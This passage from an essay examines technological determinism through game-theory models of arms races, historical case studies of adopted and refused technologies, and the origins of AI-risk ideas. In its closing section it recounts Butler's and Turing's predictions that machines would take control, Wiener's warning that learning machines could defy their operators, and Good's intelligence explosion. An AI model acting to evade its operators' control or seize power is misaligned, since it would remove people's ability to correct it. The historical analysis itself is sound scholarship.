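Drift and momentum together make a technology hard to regulate. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people have built their factories, careers and suburbs around it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. It can be less severe for a country that adopts a technology late, because that country can study the ones that adopted it early, as the Feenberg essay advises China to do with the car.

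### Rivals who would both rather wait

Even people who can see the consequences and have not yet invested anything may be unable to stop. Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each develop a powerful new weapon now or wait until they understand it better. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
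| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Everyone in this story still controls their own decisions, but nobody wants the result, and the weapon has no will. The game also passes Winner's test, because replacing the leaders of both states would not change the result if the new leaders ranked the outcomes in the same way.

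Now suppose that some authority can impose a penalty of 2 on any state that races.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 0 by racing. Waiting is now better in both cases, so both states wait, even though the weapon and the states' ambitions have not changed.

The penalty has to be greater than 1, because a state gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. It also has to be likely. A penalty of 2, for example, will deter a state only if inspectors have a better than one in two chance of catching it. Both states should be willing to pay for the inspectors as long as each pays less than 1, because each is better off by 1 when both wait than when both race.

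Rivals can sometimes hold back without an authority to make them, if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. If they expect four rounds on average and never know which will be the last, a state that waits would get 3 per round, or 12 in total. A state that races at once would get 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other three, or 10 in total. With fewer than two expected rounds, racing gives the higher total. This restraint also breaks down if the rivals can't see what each other is doing, or if the winner of one round can end the contest.

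This argument depends on the numbers in the table, and real rivals have no such table. Suppose the weapon is so dangerous to its own makers that a state racing alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. A state will then wait if it is sure its rival will wait, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, it should wait only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is better than two in three. In this version, a race can start simply because both sides believe it is inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who allow that technology may not drive history but think it matters a great deal that influential people believe it does.

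### Selection

The rivals in the game know what they stand to lose, but competition can have a similar effect when nobody looks ahead. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits which combinations of technology and social organization can last. Societies try different combinations for reasons including religion, fashion and accident. Those that become rich and strong expand or are imitated, while the others adapt, shrink or lose their independence. Dafoe called this theory military–economic adaptationism. The outcome can look purposeful even though nobody intended it, much as in natural selection.

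A small difference in growth is enough to give a technique's users a much larger share of the world's output over time. Suppose they produce 10 units out of 100 at the start, and their output grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 1 per cent. After a century, the users produce 10 × 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 192 units, and everyone else produces 90 × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 243. The users' share has risen from 10 per cent to about 44 per cent.

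| Years | Users' share of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 150 | 68% |
| 200 | 85% |

In this example, most of the world's production would come to rely on the technique even if every society kept its own customs for two hundred years. Nobody switches to the technique, and its users don't have to persuade or conquer anyone, or even know that it is the reason for their growth.

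But the others' output still grows 2.7-fold in the first century, and they may not mind having a smaller share of a much larger total. The change in shares endangers them only if the users can turn their wealth into something the others can't ignore, such as an army or the means to buy up their land. The example also assumes that the difference in growth lasts. If, after thirty years, the others found another way to grow by 3 per cent a year, the users' share would stop at about 17 per cent.

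Dafoe's mechanism covers less than Ellul's automatism, which is a strength. Ellul expected the most efficient method to win in every field. The competition Dafoe describes favours only methods that add to wealth or military strength, so it gives no reason to expect a family to replace its old stove. It favours methods that make people happy only if happy people also produce more or fight better.

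Dafoe thought that historians disagree about determinism partly because they look at different scales. Someone who spends five years studying a single laboratory will see engineers arguing and officials choosing between designs, while someone who compares all the world's states over five centuries will notice that almost every one ended up with firearms. They can both be right. Dafoe's account is a more careful version of Ellul's remark about the motorway, in which individual decisions are real but invisible from a distance, and it adds a reason why those decisions should lead in one direction overall.

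Even over a few decades, though, selection can be slow and uneven. In the nineteenth century, Qing China and Meiji Japan both faced stronger Western powers. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan modernized its state while China failed to, and, as their title suggests, they look for the answer in the ruling elites' beliefs. If those beliefs explain the difference, outside pressure alone did not determine what either country did. A defender of Dafoe could reply that China suffered heavily for its failure and that the dynasty fell in 1912. That is fair, but the rulers' beliefs still made a great difference to the lives of people in those decades.

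### When people should be able to steer

None of these mechanisms needs a will, but each depends on certain conditions. Control is likely to fail when rivals fear falling behind, when people have already put a lot of money and effort into a system, and when nobody can enforce a limit. It should succeed when these conditions are absent. Ellul's claim that technique accepts no limits from outside doesn't show where to look for exceptions.

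The French speed limits of 1973 met the conditions for success fairly well. One government had authority over all the drivers, the police could catch a reasonable number of offenders, and nobody had to rebuild the roads. Two hostile states with secret weapons programmes are at the opposite extreme, because no government stands above them and an agreement is worth little unless each can see what the other is doing. Most cases, including the competition between AI companies, lie in between. Cases in which whole societies turned down a powerful technology are especially useful for testing the theory.

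The conditions also change over time, and people can change some of them deliberately. Rivals in a race invest more each year, so an agreement that would have been easy to carry out at the start may later require them to close factories and dismiss thousands of workers. The penalty in the game would then have to be larger, because a state that stopped would lose its investment as well as its advantage. But better inspection makes a given penalty more effective.

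Reverse adaptation fits this scheme less well. The other mechanisms leave people wanting something they can't get, and a treaty or a law might help them get it. But if people's wishes have adjusted to the technology, they may no longer want anything different. In the game, the two states would have come to value the race for its own sake and would no longer give a 3 to waiting together, so neither would accept an authority's offer to enforce a limit.

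It isn't obvious that such people have lost control of anything. Pelto found that the Skolts who benefited from the snowmobile soon needed washing machines, telephones and chain saws too. A young herder who grew up with these may prefer them to a winter on skis with the reindeer, and the herder's grandparents might have preferred them too, given the choice. To call this a loss of control, one would have to show that the older Skolts would have rejected the whole exchange if they had seen it in advance, or that the younger ones would reject it if they knew the old life well enough to compare. Winner's account doesn't settle either point, nor would a penalty on snowmobiles.

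## Does the history of technology support the thesis?

If earlier technical steps settle the later ones, people working separately from the same knowledge should arrive at the same inventions at about the same time, and they often have. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had each devised a telephone by 1876, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both presented natural selection in 1858, and several people claimed to have invented the telescope. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

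Later writers have mostly agreed, at least about famous inventions. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which two or more people invented independently at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from an accident or an experimental error.

Robert K. Merton, who wrote the introduction to the American edition of Ellul's book, was more careful. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton thought that both social needs and developments within science could direct their attention. That matters for Ellul's thesis because governments and firms can decide which problems many people are paid to think about.

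### How common is simultaneous invention?

Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 inventions made independently by more than one person doesn't show how common such inventions are, because they didn't count the ones with only one inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews later studies that tried to count both kinds.

| What researchers examined | How they recognized a repeated discovery | Share |
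|---|---|---|
| 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, surveyed in 1966 | Someone else had already published the respondent's current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams had worked on the same structure independently | 2.9% |
| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the word in the same year | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
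| American patent applications, 1996–2012 | The patent office had to decide who invented first | 0.02% |

These shares are small, but they are averages over all research, most of which has little influence. Important ideas attract more people. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as a typical one.

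Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly what would have happened if the first discoverer had given up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the idea in any year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For an important idea with a 10 per cent chance each year, that chance falls to 12 per cent. So losing any one person would probably not prevent a big step, but it could easily prevent a smaller one. This mostly supports Ellul, whose thesis is about the big steps. But Clancy points out that some ideas that turn out to matter a great deal look unimportant beforehand, and few people are looking for them.

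Long separations between scientists also test the thesis. During the First World War, scientists on each side had trouble getting the other's journals, and the titles of their papers became less alike every year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Both groups started from much the same knowledge but took different next steps. Ellul could reply that these were scientists rather than engineers, and that the war gave the two sides different things to work on. The second reply would concede that politics influences the direction of research.

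Kelly (2010) uses simultaneous invention to argue that the same sequence of inventions would appear again if history were rerun. He cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who analysed Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found the pattern one would expect if inventors were interchangeable and almost random. But inventors can be interchangeable without every invention being inevitable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inventions, and each attracts 0.8 successful inventors on average, purely by chance. Roughly 449 of them (1,000 × e^−0.8) would have no inventor, 360 would have one, and 191 would have two or more. A historian could compile a long list of simultaneous inventions from the 191 without noticing that 449 others never appeared.

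### From invention to use

Even when several people invent the same thing, someone has to decide to use it. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* mentions the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented independently in the 1930s. Whittle applied for his patent in 1930 but let it lapse five years later, because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee and the Air Ministry wouldn't pay it. A German jet flew in 1939 and a British one in 1941. Both countries were able to develop the engine, but when they did so depended on who was willing to pay for it.

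Ogburn and Thomas's own list includes a longer delay. It counts the laws of heredity as a multiple discovery because Gregor Mendel presented them in 1865 and three botanists found them again in 1900. The rediscovery is good evidence that Mendel wasn't indispensable, but hardly anyone used his findings during the 35 years in between.

Ellul made a similar distinction in *The Technological System*. He thought industrial countries would make the same discoveries within months of each other, so spies would find little worth stealing, but he admitted that putting a discovery into practice can require huge investments that not every country can make. He also wrote that no government could gain a decisive lead in any field, and gave the example of space research, where the Americans and Russians took turns in the lead. But the Americans had landed on the moon eight years before the book came out,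 and nobody else managed it in the following fifty years. Soviet engineers knew how rockets work, but their government gave up its moon programme in the 1970s after four failed launches of its largest rocket.

### Who settled the design?

Ellul believed that designs, like discoveries, converge. He wrote that engineers may begin with several possibilities, but testing eventually leaves only one. His example was the nuclear reactor. The United States chose enriched uranium, while France and Britain chose natural uranium, partly because they wanted plutonium for bombs. He concluded that, after much expense, France and Britain had to accept that enriched uranium was "the only usable formula". Both countries did switch, but Canada didn't, and its natural-uranium reactors have supplied a large part of Ontario's electricity for decades.

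His example from television is better. France chose a picture of 819 lines in the 1940s, and other European countries later settled on 625. The French picture was sharper, but France had to give it up to share the common standard. Convergence is likely when equipment has to work with other people's equipment, but the version that prevails may be the common one rather than the best.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the bicycle to offer a rival account of how designs become fixed. In the 1870s the standard machine was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel took the rider further with each turn, about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. But the rider sat high up and could easily pitch over the front.

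Pinch and Bijker called people who shared a view of the bicycle a "relevant social group". *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists several, including producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists, and people who disliked bicycles altogether. The young men enjoyed the danger of a machine that many women and older men considered unsafe. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretive flexibility" for this lack of an agreed meaning. They argued that it left the design open, because the groups wanted different problems solved.

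The air tyre shows how such a dispute can end. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes on the theory, recounts that few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. Then riders found that it made them faster, which won over the sporting cyclists, although Dunlop hadn't set out to increase speed. By 1898 everybody took it for granted that a bicycle was low and had a diamond frame, a chain and air tyres.

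*The Social Construction of Technology*, by Klein and Kleinman, summarizes the general claim that technical facts leave several designs possible, so whichever one people end up with, "it could have been different". The bicycle supports this only in part. Users first decided that speed mattered more than looks. After that, a race could show which tyre was faster, and the air tyre won easily. Ellul's automatism describes the second stage, the race, quite well, but it leaves out the first, in which people had to agree on what to measure. It's also hard to believe that any combination of Victorian social groups would have kept the penny-farthing as the standard bicycle once a chain and gears could give a small wheel the same range.

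### Machine tools and the power to choose

The groups in the bicycle story were customers, who could refuse to buy. The historian Noble, in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, studied a technology whose users had little say. After the Second World War, American engineers looked for ways to automate machine tools such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal parts. General Electric developed one method, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In the other main method, numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part mathematically and turned the description into commands for the machine.

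The American air force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1949 and 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, partly because the designers had underestimated how much machinists knew. Noble argued that industry pursued them anyway because managers wanted to take control of the work away from the machinists. Managers at General Electric, which had just been through the largest strike in its history, regarded record-playback's need for a machinist as a defect. In the late 1960s the sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed larger shops that had adopted numerical control and found that planning had moved from the shop floor to the office. Noble thought it was no coincidence that a technology developed under managers had increased their authority.

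If Noble is right, people with power adopted a method for their own reasons before it was the most efficient one, which contradicts automatism. But that doesn't mean everyone was in control. It may have made little difference to a machinist whether the new machine came from an inner law of technique or from an executive's decision.

But managers may have had technical reasons too. The air force wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft, which a machinist could hardly have cut by hand for the machine to copy. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says numerical control succeeded both because it could automate general-purpose machines and because it gave managers more control. Noble's evidence makes the second reason hard to ignore, but it can't show how record-playback would have performed with $62 million in funding.

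After Noble expanded his argument in *Forces of Production* (1984), Kuttner and James Fallows raised a different objection in *The New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company in Michigan, wrote that the aerospace firms in the book owned fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use. He argued that the new machines had made the work more skilled in most small shops. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but objected to its implication that automation almost always oppresses workers. So the same technology could weaken machinists' position in one place and help them in another, depending on who did the programming. This variation weakens Noble's conclusion about work but strengthens his case against determinism.

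More recent evidence is mixed. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* traces the spread of the later, computerized version from 1970 to 2010. Industries more exposed to it raised their productivity and employed fewer production workers. So the machines did eventually become efficient, as Ellul would have expected. But union members were shielded from the job losses, so institutions still affected who bore them.

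### The Minitel

In France, users changed a system after the engineers had finished it. The French post and telephone administration tested the Minitel, a small terminal that connected to the telephone line, in 1980 and launched it nationally in 1982. It gave terminals away to millions of households, expecting people to use them to look things up. According to the Center for American Progress, which interviewed Andrew Feenberg, hackers then broke into a commercial site and used it to send messages to other visitors. The site's owners were alarmed until they saw that they could make money from messaging.

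Feenberg, in *From Information to Communication*, notes that most countries' experiments with such systems failed, despite confident predictions from theorists of the "information age". He attributes the French success to design decisions that allowed users to redirect the system towards human communication. This is good evidence against the idea that a technology plays out its hand, as Postman put it, because the system's main use changed after its introduction. It is weaker evidence of popular control, since the hackers could suggest a use, but messaging lasted because companies profited from it. The Minitel closed in 2012, long after the World Wide Web had drawn its users away.

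The histories of the bicycle, the machine tool and the Minitel all count against the claim that earlier steps determine later ones in detail. They offer little evidence about whether people can decline an efficient method, because in each case people adopted some version of the new technology. Answering that question requires cases in which people refused an efficient method.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

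The most famous refusal of a technology is largely a myth. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms after 1637 and did without them for over two hundred years. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains why Japanese historians reject the story. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, but his officials were mainly interested in swords, which distinguished warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer.

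Villagers kept many guns. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000, while the warriors had 200. A group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Enomoto also cites the American historian David Howell, whose article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) is one of the few works in English to refute Perrin.

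The Japanese did largely give up shooting at each other. Lords and villagers informally agreed not to fire on one another, and villagers who took guns to a protest used them to give signals. Each village also supervised its own guns, and one man lost the use of his because his neighbours thought him selfish. Demand from the warriors fell. Gunsmiths in the town of Sakai made nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 but were making only a fraction of that by 1700.

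This restraint lasted for about two centuries, while Japan had a single government and fought no foreign wars. European armies kept improving their weapons during that time. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's guns were badly out of date, and its rulers bought and made modern ones as fast as they could. The real history is therefore less useful to Ellul's critics than Perrin's version. It shows that a society can own an efficient weapon and choose not to use it, but that this becomes much harder when a stronger rival appears.

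### A pause, a cancellation and a treaty

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread a disease. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The American government turned the rules into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, when the expected dangers hadn't appeared.

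The biologists who called for the pause were cited earlier as evidence against Ellul's claim that technicians lack any standpoint for judging the system. They are weaker evidence that researchers can refuse a technology. The general pause lasted about eight months, covered only some experiments, and ended in an agreement on how to continue. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. There was little to gain by going ahead during the pause, and the biologists could easily watch each other because there were few of them and they published what they did. Asilomar shows that researchers can slow down to look for dangers, but not that they could have stopped for good if the dangers had been real and the profits large.

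Four years before Asilomar, the United States gave up its supersonic airliner. Boeing had the contract, and the government had been paying most of the development costs since the 1960s. Opponents objected to the expense, the sonic boom and possible damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971 both houses of Congress refused further money, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. Rival projects went ahead, but the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, and only two airlines bought the Anglo-French Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban stood for more than fifty years.

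Ellul knew about this case. In *The Technological System* he endorsed the statement that people never forgo a technical device, "without exception", but a few lines later he conceded that the United States had forgone one. He called it "very rare to find man deliberately renouncing the use of a technological possibility". That may be true, but it contradicts "without exception". The cancellation lasted partly because Concorde lost money. If Concorde had been a great commercial success, Congress would probably have come under heavy pressure to reverse the decision.

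Biological weapons are a harder case for him, because the Soviet Union went ahead in secret and on a huge scale. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme under cover of a civilian organization, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

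The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Although American officials suspected from about 1980 that the Soviets were cheating, the United States didn't restart its own programme. Its nuclear weapons could deter an attack, which made restraint easier. Nixon's government had also heard the argument that a rich country gains nothing by developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poor ones could copy. By that reasoning, the weapon's efficiency was a reason to give it up.

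One country's refusal doesn't stop a technology that many others can develop. Suppose ten countries can develop it, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A treaty helps mainly by making each country's decision depend on the others'. But the Soviet case shows that a treaty without inspections may do little. If one country breaks the treaty, the effect on those that keep it depends on whether the violator can use the technology against them.

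### Counting the refusals

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects for artificial intelligence, has tried to study refusals more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because using it would have harmed others. It sensibly excludes cases like a manager dropping a product that would lose money, since Ellul could easily explain that decision.

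One case is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and attributes the restraint of countries and organizations mainly to opposition from scientists and others. That restraint is not yet firm, because most of the benefit lies in the future and a single country could still decide to start.

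The collection has the same problem as Ogburn and Thomas's list. Its compilers looked for refusals and found some, just as Ogburn and Thomas had looked for repeated inventions, so neither list can establish how often such cases occur. To estimate that, a researcher would have to start from a list of promising technologies drawn up before anyone knew which ones people would adopt.

In 1967 the American forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel of experts had judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications to have come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. This fits poorly with the idea that everything possible gets done. But many of the missing innovations may have been too expensive or impossible, and the panel didn't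 separate those from the ones that people had turned down.

### What would refute Ellul?

Ellul's law of irreversible progress allows for the rejection of individual technologies. In *The Technological Society* he explained that the law applies to technique as a whole, not to any one technique. Americans could do without supersonic airliners forever, and the law would still hold as long as technical progress continued elsewhere.

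A law of this kind can be sound even if it has exceptions. An insurance company's table of death rates isn't wrong because one customer lives to 103. But the table gives specific rates, so if too many customers lived to 103, we would know it was wrong. Ellul did not say how many refusals would show that his law was wrong.

A law about technology as a whole also leaves people a lot of control. Suppose a country has five ways to generate electricity and an even chance of refusing each one. The chance that it refuses all five is one in 32. It will almost certainly have electricity, even though its citizens were free to refuse each kind of power station. Someone who looked only at the total would see a steady advance that nobody could stop. But under this version of the law people can still choose between a coal plant and a dam, which is the kind of choice that most people who want control over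 technology want.

To refute the law of the whole, an industrial country at peace would have to deliberately cut back most of its methods and live without them for several generations. Nobody has found such a country. Japan as Perrin describes it would have come closest, at least in weapons, but it wasn't industrial. Enomoto suggests that Perrin's story appealed in the 1970s to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Even a real case might not have refuted Ellul's law, because the law applies only within a given civilization.

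Ellul also defended his claim about automatism by arguing that people give up a method that is excellent from one standpoint only because they have found it "less efficient on other scores". By this argument, Congress gave up the supersonic airliner because it had noticed some inefficiencies, such as the noise. But a sonic boom bothers the people underneath without making the aircraft slower or more expensive to fly. If their annoyance counts as inefficiency, so does anything that anyone dislikes, and automatism becomes the claim that people adopt the methods they prefer.

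This defence fails if the measure of efficiency is agreed before the decision. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses a suitable case, the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease. Pfizer's 2020 covid vaccine trial enrolled about 44,000 people, of whom 170 had fallen ill when the company calculated its main result. A challenge trial could have produced a number of infections with perhaps a hundred volunteers. Thousands of people offered to take part, but no country ran one before the first vaccines were in use, largely because doctors were reluctant to infect healthy people with a disease they couldn't reliably cure.

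If efficiency is measured by the number of volunteers needed to find out whether a vaccine works, people declined the more efficient method for a moral reason. A defender of Ellul could say that a trial on healthy young adults reveals little about old people, who were in most danger. That's a fair point about the value of the results, and it may have influenced some of the decisions, but doctors would have had the moral objection even if the results had applied to everyone.

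Cases like this refute automatism as a law without exceptions. A weaker version is that refusals don't last when rivals go ahead and gain by it. This version can be tested, and some evidence counts against it. Austria has kept to its 1978 vote against nuclear power for nearly half a century, while several of its neighbours built reactors. But Austria has a lot of hydroelectric power and can buy electricity from those neighbours, so it has given up fairly little by refusing.

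Japan's delay until 1997 in allowing heart transplants from brain-dead donors is a stricter test. The Japanese knew that surgeons elsewhere were saving patients this way by the 1980s, yet their rich and technically advanced country held out for decades. The delay harmed a small number of very ill people, who could neither outvote the rest of the country nor threaten it. If the delay had left Japan open to invasion, the government would hardly have waited so long.

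## How did the idea reach the debate about AI?

People who worry about AI share several ideas with Ellul, but that doesn't prove they got them from him. Showing influence takes a citation, a quotation or a record of what somebody read. By this standard, most of the worry about AI comes from a separate line of writers that begins about ninety years before Ellul's book.

### From Butler to Turing

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler argued that machines evolve too, much faster than animals, because people's need for useful machines takes the place of natural selection. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

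Butler's letter contains two arguments. In the first, machines become superior to people and keep them as domestic animals. In the second, people lose control through dependence, as every day more of them spend their lives tending machines. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed, repair and build them. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". That is close to Ellul's view, but the same reasoning would mean that crops control people, who can't give up farming either, and few would accept that conclusion.

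Butler was at least half joking, and the letter also discusses courtship between steam engines. He reworked it for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In its chapter *The Book of the Machines*, a scholar in an imaginary country says he fears the speed at which machines are changing. He admits that the existing ones are harmless in themselves, but he wants to destroy the most advanced while people still can. He answers the objection that machines aren't conscious by saying that nobody looking at the hot, lifeless young earth would have expected consciousness to appear there either. His countrymen eventually destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

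Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, knew the novel. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Turing used only Butler's argument about superior machines and left out the one about dependence.

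### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an article on the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts that Wiener gave up on the article after an editor made him rewrite it and then wanted to combine the two drafts. In the article, he warned that machines would do what people asked, even if people should have asked for something else. He added that if machines could learn, "every degree of independence we give the machine" would also be a degree of possible defiance.

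Heystee rightly quotes the article as an early warning about AI. But it can hardly have influenced anyone, because it lay in an archive until a scholar came across it in December 2012. Wiener's influence must have come through his published work, including his popular 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) named Butler four times and attacked the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people didn't put in. His main example was a program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and adjusted those weights by reviewing its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines lose full control of them. That's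 true in the sense that the programmer couldn't foresee the moves, though he could still switch the machine off.

Wiener thought that the operator of a fast machine might reach the off switch too late. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. If a program places 1,000 wrong orders a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice and stop it, 10,000 wrong orders go out, even though the supervisor had full authority over the program the whole time. Wiener advised anyone in this position to "be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. His influence on AI safety is documented, since the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), a well-known book on the subject.

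Wiener did not mention Ellul, whose book had not yet appeared in English. But Wiener did influence Ellul, who cited him and later complained that the technological system lacks feedback, a term that cybernetics had made popular.

Wiener came closest to Ellul's subject at the end of the article, where he considered science as a process far slower than a human life. A single scientist sees only a small part of it and can't easily check whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener argued that scientists should use their imagination to work out where their new powers might lead. Ellul would probably have replied that the work would continue regardless of what they imagined.

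### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

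Whether an explosion would happen depends on how quickly the design problems get harder. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later machine is twice as fast as the one before.

| Each design problem is | Months for the first four designs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| as hard as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Any number of designs within 24 months |
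| twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 | One design a year |
| three times as hard | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Each design takes longer |

Good's argument needs something like the first row, and his definition of the machine doesn't guarantee it.

Good's intelligence explosion resembles Ellul's self-augmentation, because in both, each advance leads to others. But in Ellul's account people do the work at every step, while in Good's they stop doing it after the first machine. Good is unlikely to have taken anything from *The Technological Society*, because he had presented his ideas in talks in 1962 and 1963, before the book came out in English.

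Ellul would not have accepted the idea. In *The Technological System*, he argued that since technologies depend on one another and the system is not closed, nobody should "imagine their indefinite development". His fears for the future were about changes to people. In 1960, scientists had published forecasts for the year 2000 in a French weekly, and Ellul singled out two as the most remarkable. One was that knowledge would pass from "electronic banks" straight into the human nervous system, and the other was that governments would forbid natural reproduction.

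### Kaczynski and Joy

One way Ellul's idea reached the debate about AI was through Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and *The Washington Post* printed it in September 1995.

The political theorist Sean Fleming studied Kaczynski's papers, including footnotes that Kaczynski had left out of the published manifesto. Fleming concluded in 2021 that the manifesto combines ideas from Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski's view of technology came partly from Ellul. He described technology as a single system that has grown beyond rational control and adjusts people to its needs, and he insisted that nobody can keep its good parts and discard the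 bad ones. From Morris and Seligman he took the idea that people need to struggle for goals that matter to them. Readers noticed similarities to Lewis Mumford, but Kaczynski had not read Mumford when he wrote the manifesto.

Kaczynski reasoned that if nobody could reform the system, people could regain their freedom only by bringing it down, and that an early collapse would do less harm than a late one. He justified the killings as a way to get the public to notice his message.

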